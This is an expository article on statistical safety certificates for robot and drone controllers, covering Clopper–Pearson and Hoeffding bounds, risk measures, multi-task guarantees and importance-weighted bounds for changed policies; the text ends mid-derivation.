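# High-confidence performance bounds as safety guarantees for robot control and drone navigation

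## What a performance certificate says

A high-confidence performance bound, also called a certificate, is an upper limit on how badly a robot's controller will perform in future. Engineers compute it from the controller's past performance and attach a confidence level to show how reliable the limit is. A typical certificate is "with 95% confidence, this drone hits an obstacle in at most 8% of its flights". Certificates are useful where a robot's behaviour varies between attempts, because of wind, sensor noise or a slightly different starting position, and where nobody has equations good enough to prove what the robot will do.

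A test record alone does not establish how often a drone will collide. A drone that has flown forty times without touching anything may never collide, or it may collide once in a hundred flights, since about two in three drones with that collision rate would complete forty flights without a collision. The certificate quantifies how far luck could account for the record.

### A robot, a goal and some obstacles

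A small example from 2015 has all the parts. Kobilarov, in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Iterative Stochastic Policy Optimization*, takes a robot that is only a point with a mass, crossing a plane towards a goal with circular obstacles in the way. At each time step k the robot has a position p and a velocity v. The controller chooses an acceleration u, a random disturbance w adds itself to that choice, and the robot moves on by a time step Δt:

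v(k+1) = v(k) + Δt · (u(k) + w(k))

p(k+1) = p(k) + Δt · v(k) + ½ Δt² · (u(k) + w(k))

The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot senses into commands. Here it adds up a pull towards the goal, a correction to the velocity and a force that steers the robot away from obstacles, each multiplied by a number called a gain. The three gains are the policy's parameters, so changing any of them changes the policy.

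A *run* is one execution of the policy, from the start to success, failure or time-out. In Kobilarov's simulations the starting state, the goal and the disturbances are all random, so the same policy produces a different path each time. A *cost* is a number that scores the run, with lower being better. A common choice is the total control effort plus a penalty for ending far from the goal. The *expected cost* is the average over all the runs the policy might make. The certificate limits the expected cost, which nobody can observe. An individual run can have a much higher cost.

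A *constraint* is a condition that must hold at every step of a run. For an obstacle of radius r centred at p₀, the constraint is that the distance from p to p₀ is at least r. A run that breaks the constraint at any step counts as a violation, and the *violation probability* is the chance that a future run is a violation.

The same theory covers average costs and the probability of breaking a constraint. A constraint can be treated as a cost that is 1 if a run breaks it and 0 if it does not. If 14 out of 200 runs end in a collision, the observed average cost is 14/200, or 7%, which is also the share of runs that collided. Likewise, the expected cost is 1 × P(violation) + 0 × P(no violation), which equals P(violation). Any theorem that limits the expected value of a cost between 0 and 1 therefore also limits the probability of colliding, missing a deadline, or flying above a ceiling.

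Control theorists had been using the same device for years. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) defines its "probability of violation" through a function that equals 0 when a design meets its specification and 1 otherwise. A 0/1 score does not measure severity. Grazing a post at walking pace and hitting a wall at full speed both count as 1, and a near miss counts as 0.

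### Two probabilities in one statement

Suppose a policy fails in a fixed but unknown share of runs. A team runs the policy repeatedly, counts the failures and computes an upper limit on that share. The limit depends partly on chance because the results of the runs do, so it will sometimes be below the true share.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, gives an example in which 20 successes in 20 trials put the success rate at no less than 83.2%, with 95% confidence. The failure rate is then at most 16.8%. If the robot really fails one time in five, its chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. So if many teams tested this robot, roughly one in 87 would see a perfect record and report a false limit of 16.8%, even though it had made no mistake. The confidence level describes the procedure over all the data sets that might have come up, and it guarantees that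 such false limits are rare. The survey's figure comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a textbook construction that *CORE-RL* (2026) also uses to certify learned policies without looking inside them. With this interval, the guarantee holds for every number of runs and every true failure rate.

There are thus two chances to keep apart, and they have different letters. β is the limit on the chance that a future run fails. δ is the chance of collecting data so unrepresentative that the limit is false, which makes 1 − δ the confidence level. Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026), in *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, put both into one formula for the small aircraft that they fly past obstacles. Shortened, it is

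P( P(safe) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − δ

The P inside the brackets is the probability that, given where the vehicle is now, it will stay within a set of safe states on a future run at every step up to a stated horizon. The P outside is the probability over the past sampled runs used to compute the limit. For the drone at the start of this section, β is 0.08 and δ is 0.05. The "PAC" in the paper's title stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees of this kind. "Probably" refers to δ, and "approximately" refers to the error that β allows.

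The formula also lets us compare these certificates with other safety claims. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts such claims into three levels. At Level I, the design encourages the robot to respect a constraint, for instance through a penalty in its cost function. At Level II, the constraint holds with a stated probability, and at Level III it always holds. Polevoy and colleagues note that setting δ to 0 in their formula gives Level II. No finite number of runs can bring δ to 0 with a useful β, so a certificate computed from runs falls slightly short of Level II.

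Brunke and colleagues write the Level II condition for each time step, while the formula above covers all the steps of a run together. A robot that is safe with probability 99.9% at each of 100 steps may be safe over the whole run with a probability of only 90%. To interpret a certificate, a reader therefore needs to know which of the two it covers and how long the run is.

In ordinary speech, people often merge the two probabilities. Kobilarov's introduction gives the example "with 99% chance the robot will not collide with obstacles", and then a fuller version in which there is a 99% chance that the expected cost is below some value X and the collision probability is below some value Y. Here 99% is the confidence level and Y is the safety figure, which the short version omits. Most people would take the short version to mean one collision in a hundred runs, but if Y is 10%, the guarantee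 allows up to ten.

A confidence level is uninformative without a value for Y, since "the collision probability is at most 100%" is true with complete certainty. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) similarly notes that for performance scores between 0 and 1, the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true average but provides little insight.

The two percentages can validly be combined into one. If the formula holds for a β that the team fixed beforehand, the chance that the next run fails is at most β + δ, which covers both the chance that the data misled the team and the chance that they did not but the run fails anyway. For the drone this comes to 13%, so "with 87% chance it will not collide" would be a true sentence. It would still be a poor basis for planning a fleet, because it hides the difference between the two risks. The 8% applies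 to each flight, so a hundred flights should bring about eight collisions at worst, whereas the 5% applies to all the flights together, because if the data were unrepresentative, the limit is wrong for every flight the fleet makes.

### What the bound assumes

The runs have to be independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the random conditions of the next. This is easy to arrange in a simulator. *CORE-RL*, for example, draws a new starting state and new noise on the robot's state and actions for every run. Independence is harder to achieve on hardware, and *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. Fifty flights on one still afternoon sample the sensor noise fifty times but the weather only about once, and the usual formulas would treat them as fifty independent samples of both.

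The test conditions and the conditions the robot meets later must also come from the same probability distribution, whether over winds, obstacle layouts or starting points. The violation probability has no meaning apart from that distribution. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu considered systems whose parameters are known only to lie within certain ranges. They asked which distribution over those ranges would be reasonable enough to make the estimated probability meaningful, and studied the uniform one. When a robot moves from the simulator to the real world, the distribution usually changes to some degree, a problem known as distribution shift.

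Finally, the cost needs a known upper limit. Suppose a policy has a cost near zero on most runs and a cost of a million on one run in ten thousand. The rare disaster adds 100 to the expected cost, but 200 test runs will miss it 98% of the time. If the engineer knows in advance that no run can cost more than b, the theory can account for disasters that haven't been observed. When the cost is 1 for a safety violation and 0 otherwise, the limit is 1, so safety bounds always meet this assumption.

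Kobilarov's theory does not assume linear dynamics, Gaussian noise or convexity (the bowl-like shape that makes an optimisation problem easy). It also does not require a model of the robot, as the runs may come from the physical machine, a set of equations or a physics simulator. The policy can be three gains or a large neural network. The calculation uses only the outcomes of the runs, so it is very general but does not show what caused a failure.

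Worst-case guarantees make the opposite trade. They rule out failure entirely instead of bounding its probability, but only if the model is right. The designer models the robot, assumes a limit on the disturbances and proves that the constraint holds for every disturbance within that limit. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) does this for a quadrotor that learns to fly close to the ground. It treats the problem as a game between the controller and a hostile disturbance, and solves for the region of states within which the controller can always keep the vehicle safe. In the experiment, air from a fan that the model left out could push the quadrotor into the ground even under a robust safety policy, and the framework includes a check during flight that detects when observations stop fitting the model.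 Assuming larger disturbances from the outset would also help, but it shrinks the safe region and leaves the robot less room to do its job.

### From robust control to policies that are still learning

Control engineers turned to sampling largely because exact worst-case analysis took too much computation. Many of the problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves large instances in reasonable time, and the approximations that are practical to compute can be much too cautious. Stengel and Ryan (1991) proposed a simpler method in *Stochastic robustness of linear time-invariant control systems*. It draws a system's uncertain parameters at random many times, computes the eigenvalues that determine whether each resulting controlled system is stable, and reports the share of unstable cases as the "probability of instability". The paper also gave confidence intervals for this probability, so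 both layers, the probability and the confidence in its estimate, were there from early on. Ray and Stengel applied the method to a flexible robot arm in *A monte carlo approach to the analysis of control system robustness* and to an aircraft with forward-swept wings in *Application of stochastic robustness to aircraft control systems*.

In the mid-1990s, *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, by Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, derived explicit sample sizes for a β and δ chosen in advance, far smaller than the classical results had required. A later formula from Alamo and colleagues shows that lowering β, the bound on the failure rate, takes many more samples than raising the confidence, 1 − δ. For a fixed design that passes every test, (1/β) · ln(1/δ) samples suffice. Doubling the number of samples halves β if δ is held fixed, or raises the confidence from 95% to 99.75% if β is held fixed.

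Many engineers still regarded the probabilistic approach as riskier, fit only for cases where a small chance of failure did not matter. In *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) argued that the worst-case approach could be the riskier one, because its "guarantees with certainty" hold only inside the set of disturbances that the designer thought of. They compared two controllers on a simple system with two uncertain parameters. The first was stable for every parameter value in the designer's set, while the second failed for about 0.02% of the set. But the parameters had a 9% chance of falling outside the set, where the first controller did badly. Its overall probability of instability was 2.3%, 112 times that of the second. The example shows that a controller with a worst-case proof isn't always safer than one without, but a single toy system with hand-picked numbers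 can't show how often this happens in practice.

All this work concerned designs that stay fixed during testing. Even the methods that improve a design step by step, as Alamo and colleagues describe them, test each new candidate on a new set of samples. A robot that learns changes its policy after every batch of runs, and testing each version from scratch is slow, or dangerous on real hardware. In 2015, Kobilarov proposed reweighting the results of earlier policies after each update to bound the new policy's expected cost and collision probability before it has run. Training can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. To make the reweighting possible, he draws the gains for each run at random from a *policy distribution*, which the robot moves and narrows as it learns. His certificate therefore covers a robot that draws its gains this way, rather than one with a single fixed set of gains.

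## Certifying a fixed policy from its own runs

In the simplest case, the policy never changes and the certificate uses only that policy's own runs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Finish all tuning and fix the policy.
2. Write down what counts as a failure, the highest acceptable failure rate (β), the error rate of the certificate (δ) and the number of runs (n).
3. Make n independent runs under the conditions the robot will meet, and count the failures, k.
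4. Compute an upper bound on the failure rate from n, k and δ.
5. Accept the policy if the bound is at most β. Otherwise reject it.

The definition of failure in step 2 should cover more than collisions, because otherwise a drone that never takes off has a perfect record. *CORE-RL* counts a run as a failure if the robot breaks a safety limit or misses its goal. The plan also has to be set before the first run. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, list two common practices that break the assumptions: running the robot until there are enough good results, and testing while conditions change, such as the lighting at sunset.

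### Two formulas for the bound

Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, works for any cost with a known range. Suppose every run costs between 0 and b. Let μ be the true expected cost and m the average over n runs. The chance that the average falls short of the truth by ε or more is limited:

P( μ − m ≥ ε ) ≤ exp( −2nε² / b² )

The proof multiplies the total shortfall, n(μ − m), by a positive number s and takes the exponential, so that large shortfalls become enormous. Markov's inequality then applies: a non-negative quantity reaches a times its average with probability at most 1/a. Because the runs are independent, the average of the exponential splits into n factors, one for each run, and each factor is at most exp(s²b²/8) whatever the distribution of the cost. This leaves a limit of exp(ns²b²/8 − snε), which is lowest at s = 4ε/b², where it equals the right-hand side above. Setting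 that side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the certificate. With confidence 1 − δ,

μ ≤ m + b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For collisions, b is 1, so 200 runs at 95% confidence give a margin of 8.7 percentage points, regardless of how many runs fail. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

The Clopper–Pearson bound works only for outcomes of the pass-or-fail kind, and it uses their exact distribution. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of at most k failures in n runs is

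P( at most k failures ) = Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. This chance falls as p rises, and the bound is the value of p at which it reaches δ. At any higher failure rate, a record this good would have a probability below δ. The bound can therefore be false only if the team draws one of those improbably good records, which happens with probability at most δ. There is no simple formula for it except when k is 0, but statistical software returns it directly as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

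For 200 runs at 95% confidence, the two methods give these upper bounds:

| Failures | Observed rate | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.49% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.35% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 5% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 50% | 56.0% | 58.7% |

Hoeffding's margin must cover the most variable cost possible, which is 0 in half of the runs and b in the other half. When the policy does fail half the time, the two bounds nearly agree. When it fails in only 1.5% of runs, the standard deviation is 0.12 instead of 0.5, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use this lower variability to narrow the margin.

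For pass-or-fail outcomes, the Clopper–Pearson bound is never looser than Hoeffding's. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), a paper on motion planning, gives a short proof. Let p be the Clopper–Pearson bound and let a be its margin over the observed failure rate k/n. By definition, the chance of at most k failures in n runs at failure rate p is exactly δ. Hoeffding's inequality limits this chance to exp(−2na²), so δ ≤ exp(−2na²), and rearranging shows that a is at most Hoeffding's margin.

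Many textbooks teach a third method, the normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate. It is badly inaccurate in the cases that matter most for safety. If no run fails, the estimated standard error is zero, so the upper bound is 0%, even after a single run. Clopper–Pearson gives 26% after ten runs without a failure. *CORE-RL* rejects normal approximations for this reason. But according to *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking robot policies, the robotics literature typically relies on procedures that are valid only for large samples, even though hardware budgets are often too small to provide them.

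### What a perfect record is worth

If no run fails, the sum above has only one term, and the bound solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. So

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, which gives the "rule of three": n runs without a failure bound the failure rate by about 3/n. The approximation is slightly pessimistic for small n. After 20 clean runs the rule gives 15% and the exact bound is 13.9%; after 50, the figures are 6% and 5.8%. (The 16.8% quoted earlier for 20 successes comes from a two-sided interval, which reserves half of the 5% error for a limit on the other side. A safety certificate needs only the upper limit and can spend the whole 5% on it.)

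After n clean runs, no valid method can report an upper bound on the failure rate smaller than the exact value, unless it adds randomness of its own. If a method without added randomness reported a smaller bound, a policy whose true failure rate lay between the two values would produce n clean runs with probability above δ, and the reported bound would be false each time.

To get below the floor, engineers need information from outside the runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes one such source for software. If a proof rules out failure everywhere except in a region that contains a share w of the inputs, only that region needs sampling, and the number of samples falls by a factor of 1/w. If a proof could similarly rule out failure in 90% of a robot's operating conditions, certifying a 1% failure rate would take about 30 clean runs from the remaining 10% instead of 300 from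 all conditions. The saving depends on the proof being right and on knowing w.

### Accepting and rejecting

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) prove in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* that the test in step 5 accepts an unacceptable policy with probability at most δ. Their theorem does not bound the probability of rejecting an acceptable one.

With β = 5%, δ = 5% and 200 runs, the Clopper–Pearson bound is below 5% only if at most four runs fail, so the team rejects the policy if five or more fail. A policy that fails in exactly 5% of runs passes this test 2.6% of the time. A policy that fails in 2% of runs is well within the 5% limit, but it passes only 63% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a policy needs a true failure rate of about 1%. A rejection therefore often means that there were too few runs to show that the policy is safe, and the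 remedy is a larger test planned from the start. Adding runs after a rejection until the policy passes would give it several chances to pass by luck.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager tried the test on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics engine. They required a policy to have at least a 70% probability of keeping the robot's torso height between 0.5 and 1 for the whole run. They generated 20 policies by drawing random sequences of commands, and for each one repeated a ten-run test 1,000 times at δ = 0.2. A policy passes this test if it fails at most one of the ten runs. None of the policies that violated the requirement passed more than 20% of its tests, and the pass rates closely matched the theoretical curve. By the same binomial calculation, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would pass about 74% of its ten-run tests. The theoretical curves for 50, 100 and 500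 runs show that the test separates good policies from bad ones more sharply as the number of runs grows.

### Bounds on the worst runs

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager also bound two measures of risk common in finance, because neither a failure rate nor an average shows how bad the worst runs are. The *value at risk* at level τ is the cost that a share τ of runs do not exceed. If it is 40 at τ = 0.9, nine runs in ten have a cost of 40 or less, but the worst tenth could have costs of 41 or a million. The *conditional value at risk* is the average cost of that worst tenth, so it rises as those runs get worse.

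The bound on the value at risk is one of the n observed costs. When the costs are sorted from lowest to highest, it is slightly further up the list than the share τ would suggest. The binomial distribution determines how much further. With 100 runs, τ = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the bound is the 75th cost rather than the 70th. The method uses only the order of the costs, so it doesn't require a known maximum cost. It needs at least ln(δ)/ln(τ) runs. For τ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, the minimum is 299 runs, and the bound is then the highest cost observed. Certifying a 1% failure rate at the same confidence takes 299 runs without a failure, since the two problems are the same if "failure" means costing more than the bound.

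The conditional value at risk depends on how large the worst costs can be, so bounding it requires a known upper limit on the cost. The calculation moves a share ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) of the probability, which is Hoeffding's margin for b = 1, from the lowest-cost runs to the upper limit, then averages the worst 1 − τ of the result. With 100 runs and δ = 0.2, ε is 9%. At τ = 0.7, the average covers the worst 30% of the probability, so nearly a third of that 30% sits at the upper limit whatever costs the robot incurred. At τ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, the bound equals the upper limit until there are about 15,000 runs, whereas 299 runs suffice for the value at risk. Setting τ to 0 gives a bound on the expected cost, and this bound is never worse than Hoeffding's and often better.

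Vincent, Feldman and Schwager checked all four bounds in simulation at δ = 0.2, with τ = 0.7 for the two risk measures. They used the Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, for value at risk, the Swimmer for conditional value at risk, and the Ant for both expected cost and failure probability. For each measure, they fixed one 20-step sequence of commands, started the robot from a randomly disturbed position and computed the bound from 100 runs. They repeated this 1,000 times with new runs and compared the bounds with the true value, estimated from 10,000 runs. For every measure, at least 80% of the bounds were above the true value, as the theory requires. The bounds on value at risk and failure probability were close to the true values, and the other two were somewhat loose.

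Only the starting position was random in these simulations, and the same simulator produced both the test runs and the "true" value. The experiments therefore confirm the mathematics where its assumptions hold, but they do not test how well a simulator represents a robot. The same paper calculates how much a given mismatch between simulator and robot would reduce the confidence.

### Policies that learned from demonstrations

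In *behaviour cloning*, a robot learns a task by imitating human demonstrations, often given directly on the hardware. Training then needs no simulator, but without an accurate one, researchers have to evaluate the policy on the real robot. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues observe that these evaluations commonly use fewer than 50 runs, and they try to learn as much as possible from each run.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, they use a bound slightly tighter than Clopper–Pearson. Failures come in whole numbers, so a Clopper–Pearson test usually cannot match its specified error rate exactly. In the 200-run test above, it accepted a borderline policy 2.6% of the time, although the allowed rate was 5%. The tighter bound adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, so the total is no longer restricted to whole numbers and the error rate is exactly what the user specified. The gain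 is largest with few runs. However, two teams with identical records will report slightly different bounds, and a team that redraws the random number until it likes the result no longer has a valid certificate.

They also compute how far the bound falls below the true success rate on average, in the worst case over all true success rates. A team can choose any two of the confidence level, this worst-case average gap and the number of runs, and calculate the third.

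When the outcome is a continuous reward, they bound its entire distribution. The true share of runs with a reward of x or less is at most the observed share plus a fixed margin. This holds for every x at once, so the user can choose which percentile to report after seeing the results, whereas the value-at-risk bound requires choosing τ in advance. With 50 runs at 95% confidence, the standard formula gives a margin of 17 percentage points, and theirs is slightly smaller.

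To test the bounds, they changed the colours in five simulated manipulation tasks and computed 100 bounds for each task, from 40 runs each. The bounds were meant to hold with 95% confidence, and the share that held ranged from 90% to 97%. A procedure that is right 95% of the time would score 90 or fewer out of 100 about 3% of the time, so one such score among ten could plausibly be due to chance. The plain sample estimates were too optimistic about half the time. New colours for the object and the floor badly hurt the performance of the policy that handled a can, while a new cube colour made little difference to the lifting task.

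A hardware experiment tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. The table held extra objects that had not been there in training. With another red object in view, the policy succeeded in 4 of 50 runs, and the 95% lower bound on its success rate was 3.5%. With no other red object, it succeeded in 38 of 50, and the lower bound was 64.1%. Fifty runs were thus enough for a user who had required a 60% success rate to accept the policy in the second setting, though the bound still allows it to fail more than a third of the time.

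### Tasks the policy has not met

A hundred flights around one warehouse give a good estimate of a delivery drone's failure rate there, but very little information about its failure rate in another warehouse. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) certify a policy for new tasks, which may differ in building, payload or instruction. The tasks must be independent draws from one distribution, which may be unknown.

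Their certificate bounds the share of tasks on which the policy's true performance is below a threshold B, such as a 90% success rate. A team samples n tasks and runs the policy many times on each. These runs only estimate the policy's true performance on each task, so the calculation has two stages.

The team first computes a lower bound on performance for each task, with Clopper–Pearson if the outcome is pass or fail. Each of these bounds is false with a small probability α. The team then counts the tasks whose lower bound is below B. Call this number k. The remaining n − k tasks appear to pass, but a few of their bounds may be false, so the method requires only K of them to be true. The upper bound β on the share of bad tasks solves

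P( fewer than K of the n − k bounds are true ) + P( Bin(n, β) ≤ n − K ) = δ / (n + 1)

The first term is the chance that too many of the per-task bounds are false. In the second term, Bin(n, β) is the number of bad tasks in a sample of n when a share β of all tasks is bad. This term is the chance of drawing a sample with so few bad tasks. The two terms add up to the permitted error. Dividing by n + 1 lets the team try every K and keep the one that gives the lowest β.

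The second stage raises β. In their experiments, Schnitzer and colleagues set α to 1 in 10,000 and δ to 1%. With these settings, the equation gives a β of about 7% for 200 tasks that all appear to pass, compared with 2.3% if the performance on each task were known exactly. With 50 tasks, β is about 20%. More runs on each task raise the per-task bounds, so more tasks may clear the threshold, but once all of them do, only adding tasks can lower β.

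The experiments covered a grid world with two slippery bridges, two simulated walking robots of varying mass and size, and a navigation robot that follows instructions about which zones to reach and avoid. The sample sizes for the robots ranged from 50 tasks with 100 runs each to 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each. Schnitzer and colleagues compared the certificates with estimates from ten million runs per environment. The certified levels were below the estimated ones in every case, and were closest where the policy was most reliable. But even the smallest robot evaluation used 5,000 runs, which is easy in a simulator but far more than most teams could do on physical robots.

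A less demanding option is to draw a new task for every run and apply the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound. This bounds the probability of failure on one run of a new task, which is a different quantity because it doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose one policy always succeeds in 80% of warehouses and always fails in the rest, while another succeeds on 80% of runs in every warehouse. Both fail on 20% of first flights, but the first policy is useless to one customer in five. Pooling many runs from each of a few tasks and treating them all as independent does not give a valid bound on either quantity.

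The same problem can arise within a single run. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, each run contains several jobs, and each job starts from whatever state the earlier ones left behind, so one dropped part can spoil all the later jobs. The paper therefore recommends using whole runs as the statistical unit or accounting for the dependence between jobs.

### How many runs an evaluation needs

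Hardware evaluations in robot manipulation often consist of 10 to 60 runs, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). Recommended numbers are only somewhat higher. The simulation benchmark *RoboLab* (2026) uses ten runs per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points around a success rate of 50%. It recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about a single task. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that a team at the Toyota Research Institute settled on 50 hardware runs and 200 simulated runs for each task, policy and condition, without deriving either number. The same team warned of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

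Comparing two policies can take even more runs than certifying one, because both results are uncertain. *Physical AI* estimates that it takes about 356 runs per policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Sequential tests reduce these numbers by letting the team check the results after every run and stop early. Snyder and colleagues compare a new policy with an old one by keeping a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of runs, they multiply the score by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier pairs. If the new policy is no better, the score cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop as soon as the score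 reaches 20 and declare the new policy better with 95% confidence. On data from more than 4,500 hardware runs and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed sample size. Part of the reduction came from grading partial progress instead of recording only success or failure. In one comparison that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites, reaching a conclusion took 18 runs with graded scores and 80 with pass-or-fail results.

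*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) applies the same kind of running score to a single fixed policy and adds simulator results to reduce the number of physical runs. The resulting certificate of average performance is valid no matter when the team stops testing.

Early stopping saves few runs when a policy almost never fails, because even a perfect record needs a minimum number of runs to certify a given failure rate. Sixty hardware runs without a failure, for example, cannot certify a failure rate below 4.9%.

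## Certifying a changed policy from earlier runs

The bounds described so far apply only to the policy that produced the runs. A learning robot soon replaces that policy. Kobilarov's method bounds the new policy's expected cost before its first run, using only runs of earlier policies.

The method relies on the robot drawing its gains from a policy distribution, for instance a bell curve around a typical value. Learning shifts and reshapes the curve, but the old and new curves overlap. Some of the old runs therefore used gains that are likely under the new curve, and those runs are evidence about how the new policy will behave.

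### Reweighting the old runs

Let θ be the gains drawn for a run, π_old(θ) the old policy distribution and π_new(θ) the new one. After the draw, everything else in the run depends on the dynamics, the wind, the sensor noise and the starting position. Together these give each possible path τ a probability p(τ | θ), which nobody knows. The ratio between the probability of a complete run under the new distribution and under the old one is

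[ p(τ | θ) · π_new(θ) ] / [ p(τ | θ) · π_old(θ) ] = π_new(θ) / π_old(θ) = w(θ)

The unknown factor appears above and below the line, so it cancels. What remains is the likelihood ratio w, which the engineer can compute exactly, having chosen both distributions. If J is the cost of a run, then

E_new[ J ] = E_old[ w(θ) · J ]

The team estimates the new version's expected cost by multiplying each old run's cost by its weight and averaging the results. The estimate may be too high or too low for any one batch, but it is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as the old distribution can produce any gains that the new one can and the physical conditions stay the same.

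For example, suppose a drone's policy picks a low or a high obstacle-avoidance gain for each run, each with probability 50%. In 200 runs, 20 of the 100 low-gain runs and 5 of the 100 high-gain runs end in a collision, so the observed collision rate is 12.5%. The changed policy picks the high gain 80% of the time, so high-gain runs get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and low-gain runs get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimated collision rate for the changed policy is (20 × 0.4 + 5 × 1.6)/200, or 8%.

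Drawing the gains once per run means that each run's weight is a single ratio. If the robot randomised every command instead, the weight would be a product of one ratio per time step, and a product of a hundred ratios can easily be enormous or close to zero.

### When a few runs carry most of the weight

With two settings, no weight exceeds 1.6, but if the policy draws the gain from a Gaussian, the weights have no upper limit. If learning raises the Gaussian's mean by one standard deviation and keeps its width, a run whose gain was z standard deviations above the old mean gets the weight e^(z − 1/2). That is 0.6 at the old mean, 4.5 at z = 2 and 12 at z = 3.

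The margin in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the highest possible value of the quantity being averaged. Here that quantity is w · J, which has no upper limit, so the margin is infinite. Forbidding gains more than three standard deviations above the old mean would not help much, because the weight w could still reach 12, and 1,000 runs would then leave a margin of nearly 50 percentage points.

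The infinite margin reflects a real danger. After a shift of two standard deviations, half of the new distribution lies in a region where only 2.3% of the old draws fell. Of 1,000 old runs, about 23 represent half of the robot's future behaviour. If none of those 23 happened to end in a collision, the weighted average would look excellent, even though 23 runs are too few to justify it.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, described simple cases where reweighting fails. They also proved guarantees for unbounded weights, under the weak assumption that the average squared weight is finite. Kobilarov combines this condition with a method for averaging quantities that are occasionally huge.

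### Catoni's function

That method comes from Olivier Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*. The ordinary average is hard to beat if the aim is a small squared error on average. But when extreme values are possible, it is sometimes very far off, and a high-confidence bound has to cover those occasions. Catoni showed that damping the extreme values gives reliable bounds for any quantity with a finite variance. Kobilarov damps them with the function

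ψ(x) = ln( 1 + x + x²/2 )

For small x, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, because 1 + x + x²/2 gives the first three terms of the series for eˣ. For large x, it grows only logarithmically. For example, ψ(0.1) is 0.0998, ψ(1) is 0.92 and ψ(100) is 8.5.

Catoni's own estimator is a little more complicated. The ordinary mean is the number y at which the differences between the data and y add up to zero. Catoni applies a damping function to each difference and finds the y at which the damped differences add up to zero. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012), which uses the estimator to choose between gambles with unknown payoffs, describes the damping function as any increasing function between −ln(1 − x + x²/2) and ln(1 + x + x²/2). Kobilarov uses the upper limit of this range. He can average the damped values directly because his costs are never negative and he needs a bound on only one side.

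The survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) lists two drawbacks of Catoni's estimator. The user must know the variance and must fix the confidence level beforehand. The confidence level is not a problem for a certificate, which fixes it in advance anyway. Needing the variance is less serious here than in most applications, because extreme values come mainly from the weight, and the engineer can calculate how much the weight varies without making any runs.

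### Deriving the bound

Let μ be the expected cost under the new distribution, and let X = w · J be the weighted cost of one old run. For now, all N runs come from a single predecessor. The damped estimate of μ is

m = (1/(αN)) · Σ ψ(αX)

where the sum covers all runs and α is a positive number that controls the strength of the damping. A small α leaves all but the most extreme values almost unchanged.

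The certificate has to limit the chance that m falls short of μ by ε or more. As in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, the first step is to multiply the shortfall by a positive number, take the exponential and apply Markov's inequality:

P( μ − m ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−αNε) · E[ exp( αN(μ − m) ) ]

The runs are independent, so the expectation on the right splits into exp(αNμ) and N factors of the form E[ exp(−ψ(αX)) ]. Hoeffding's proof limits the corresponding factors by using the range of the cost. Kobilarov's proof uses a property of ψ:

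exp(−ψ(x)) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2

This holds because (1 + x + x²/2) · (1 − x + x²/2) equals 1 + x⁴/4, which is never below 1. Putting αX in place of x and taking the average gives

E[ exp(−ψ(αX)) ] ≤ 1 − αμ + (α²/2) · E[X²] ≤ exp( −αμ + (α²/2) · E[X²] )

The second inequality is the familiar 1 + y ≤ eʸ. When the N factors are multiplied together, they contain exp(−αNμ), which cancels the exp(αNμ) in front. The unknown cost has disappeared, and

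P( μ − m ≥ ε ) ≤ exp( −αNε + (α²N/2) · E[X²] )

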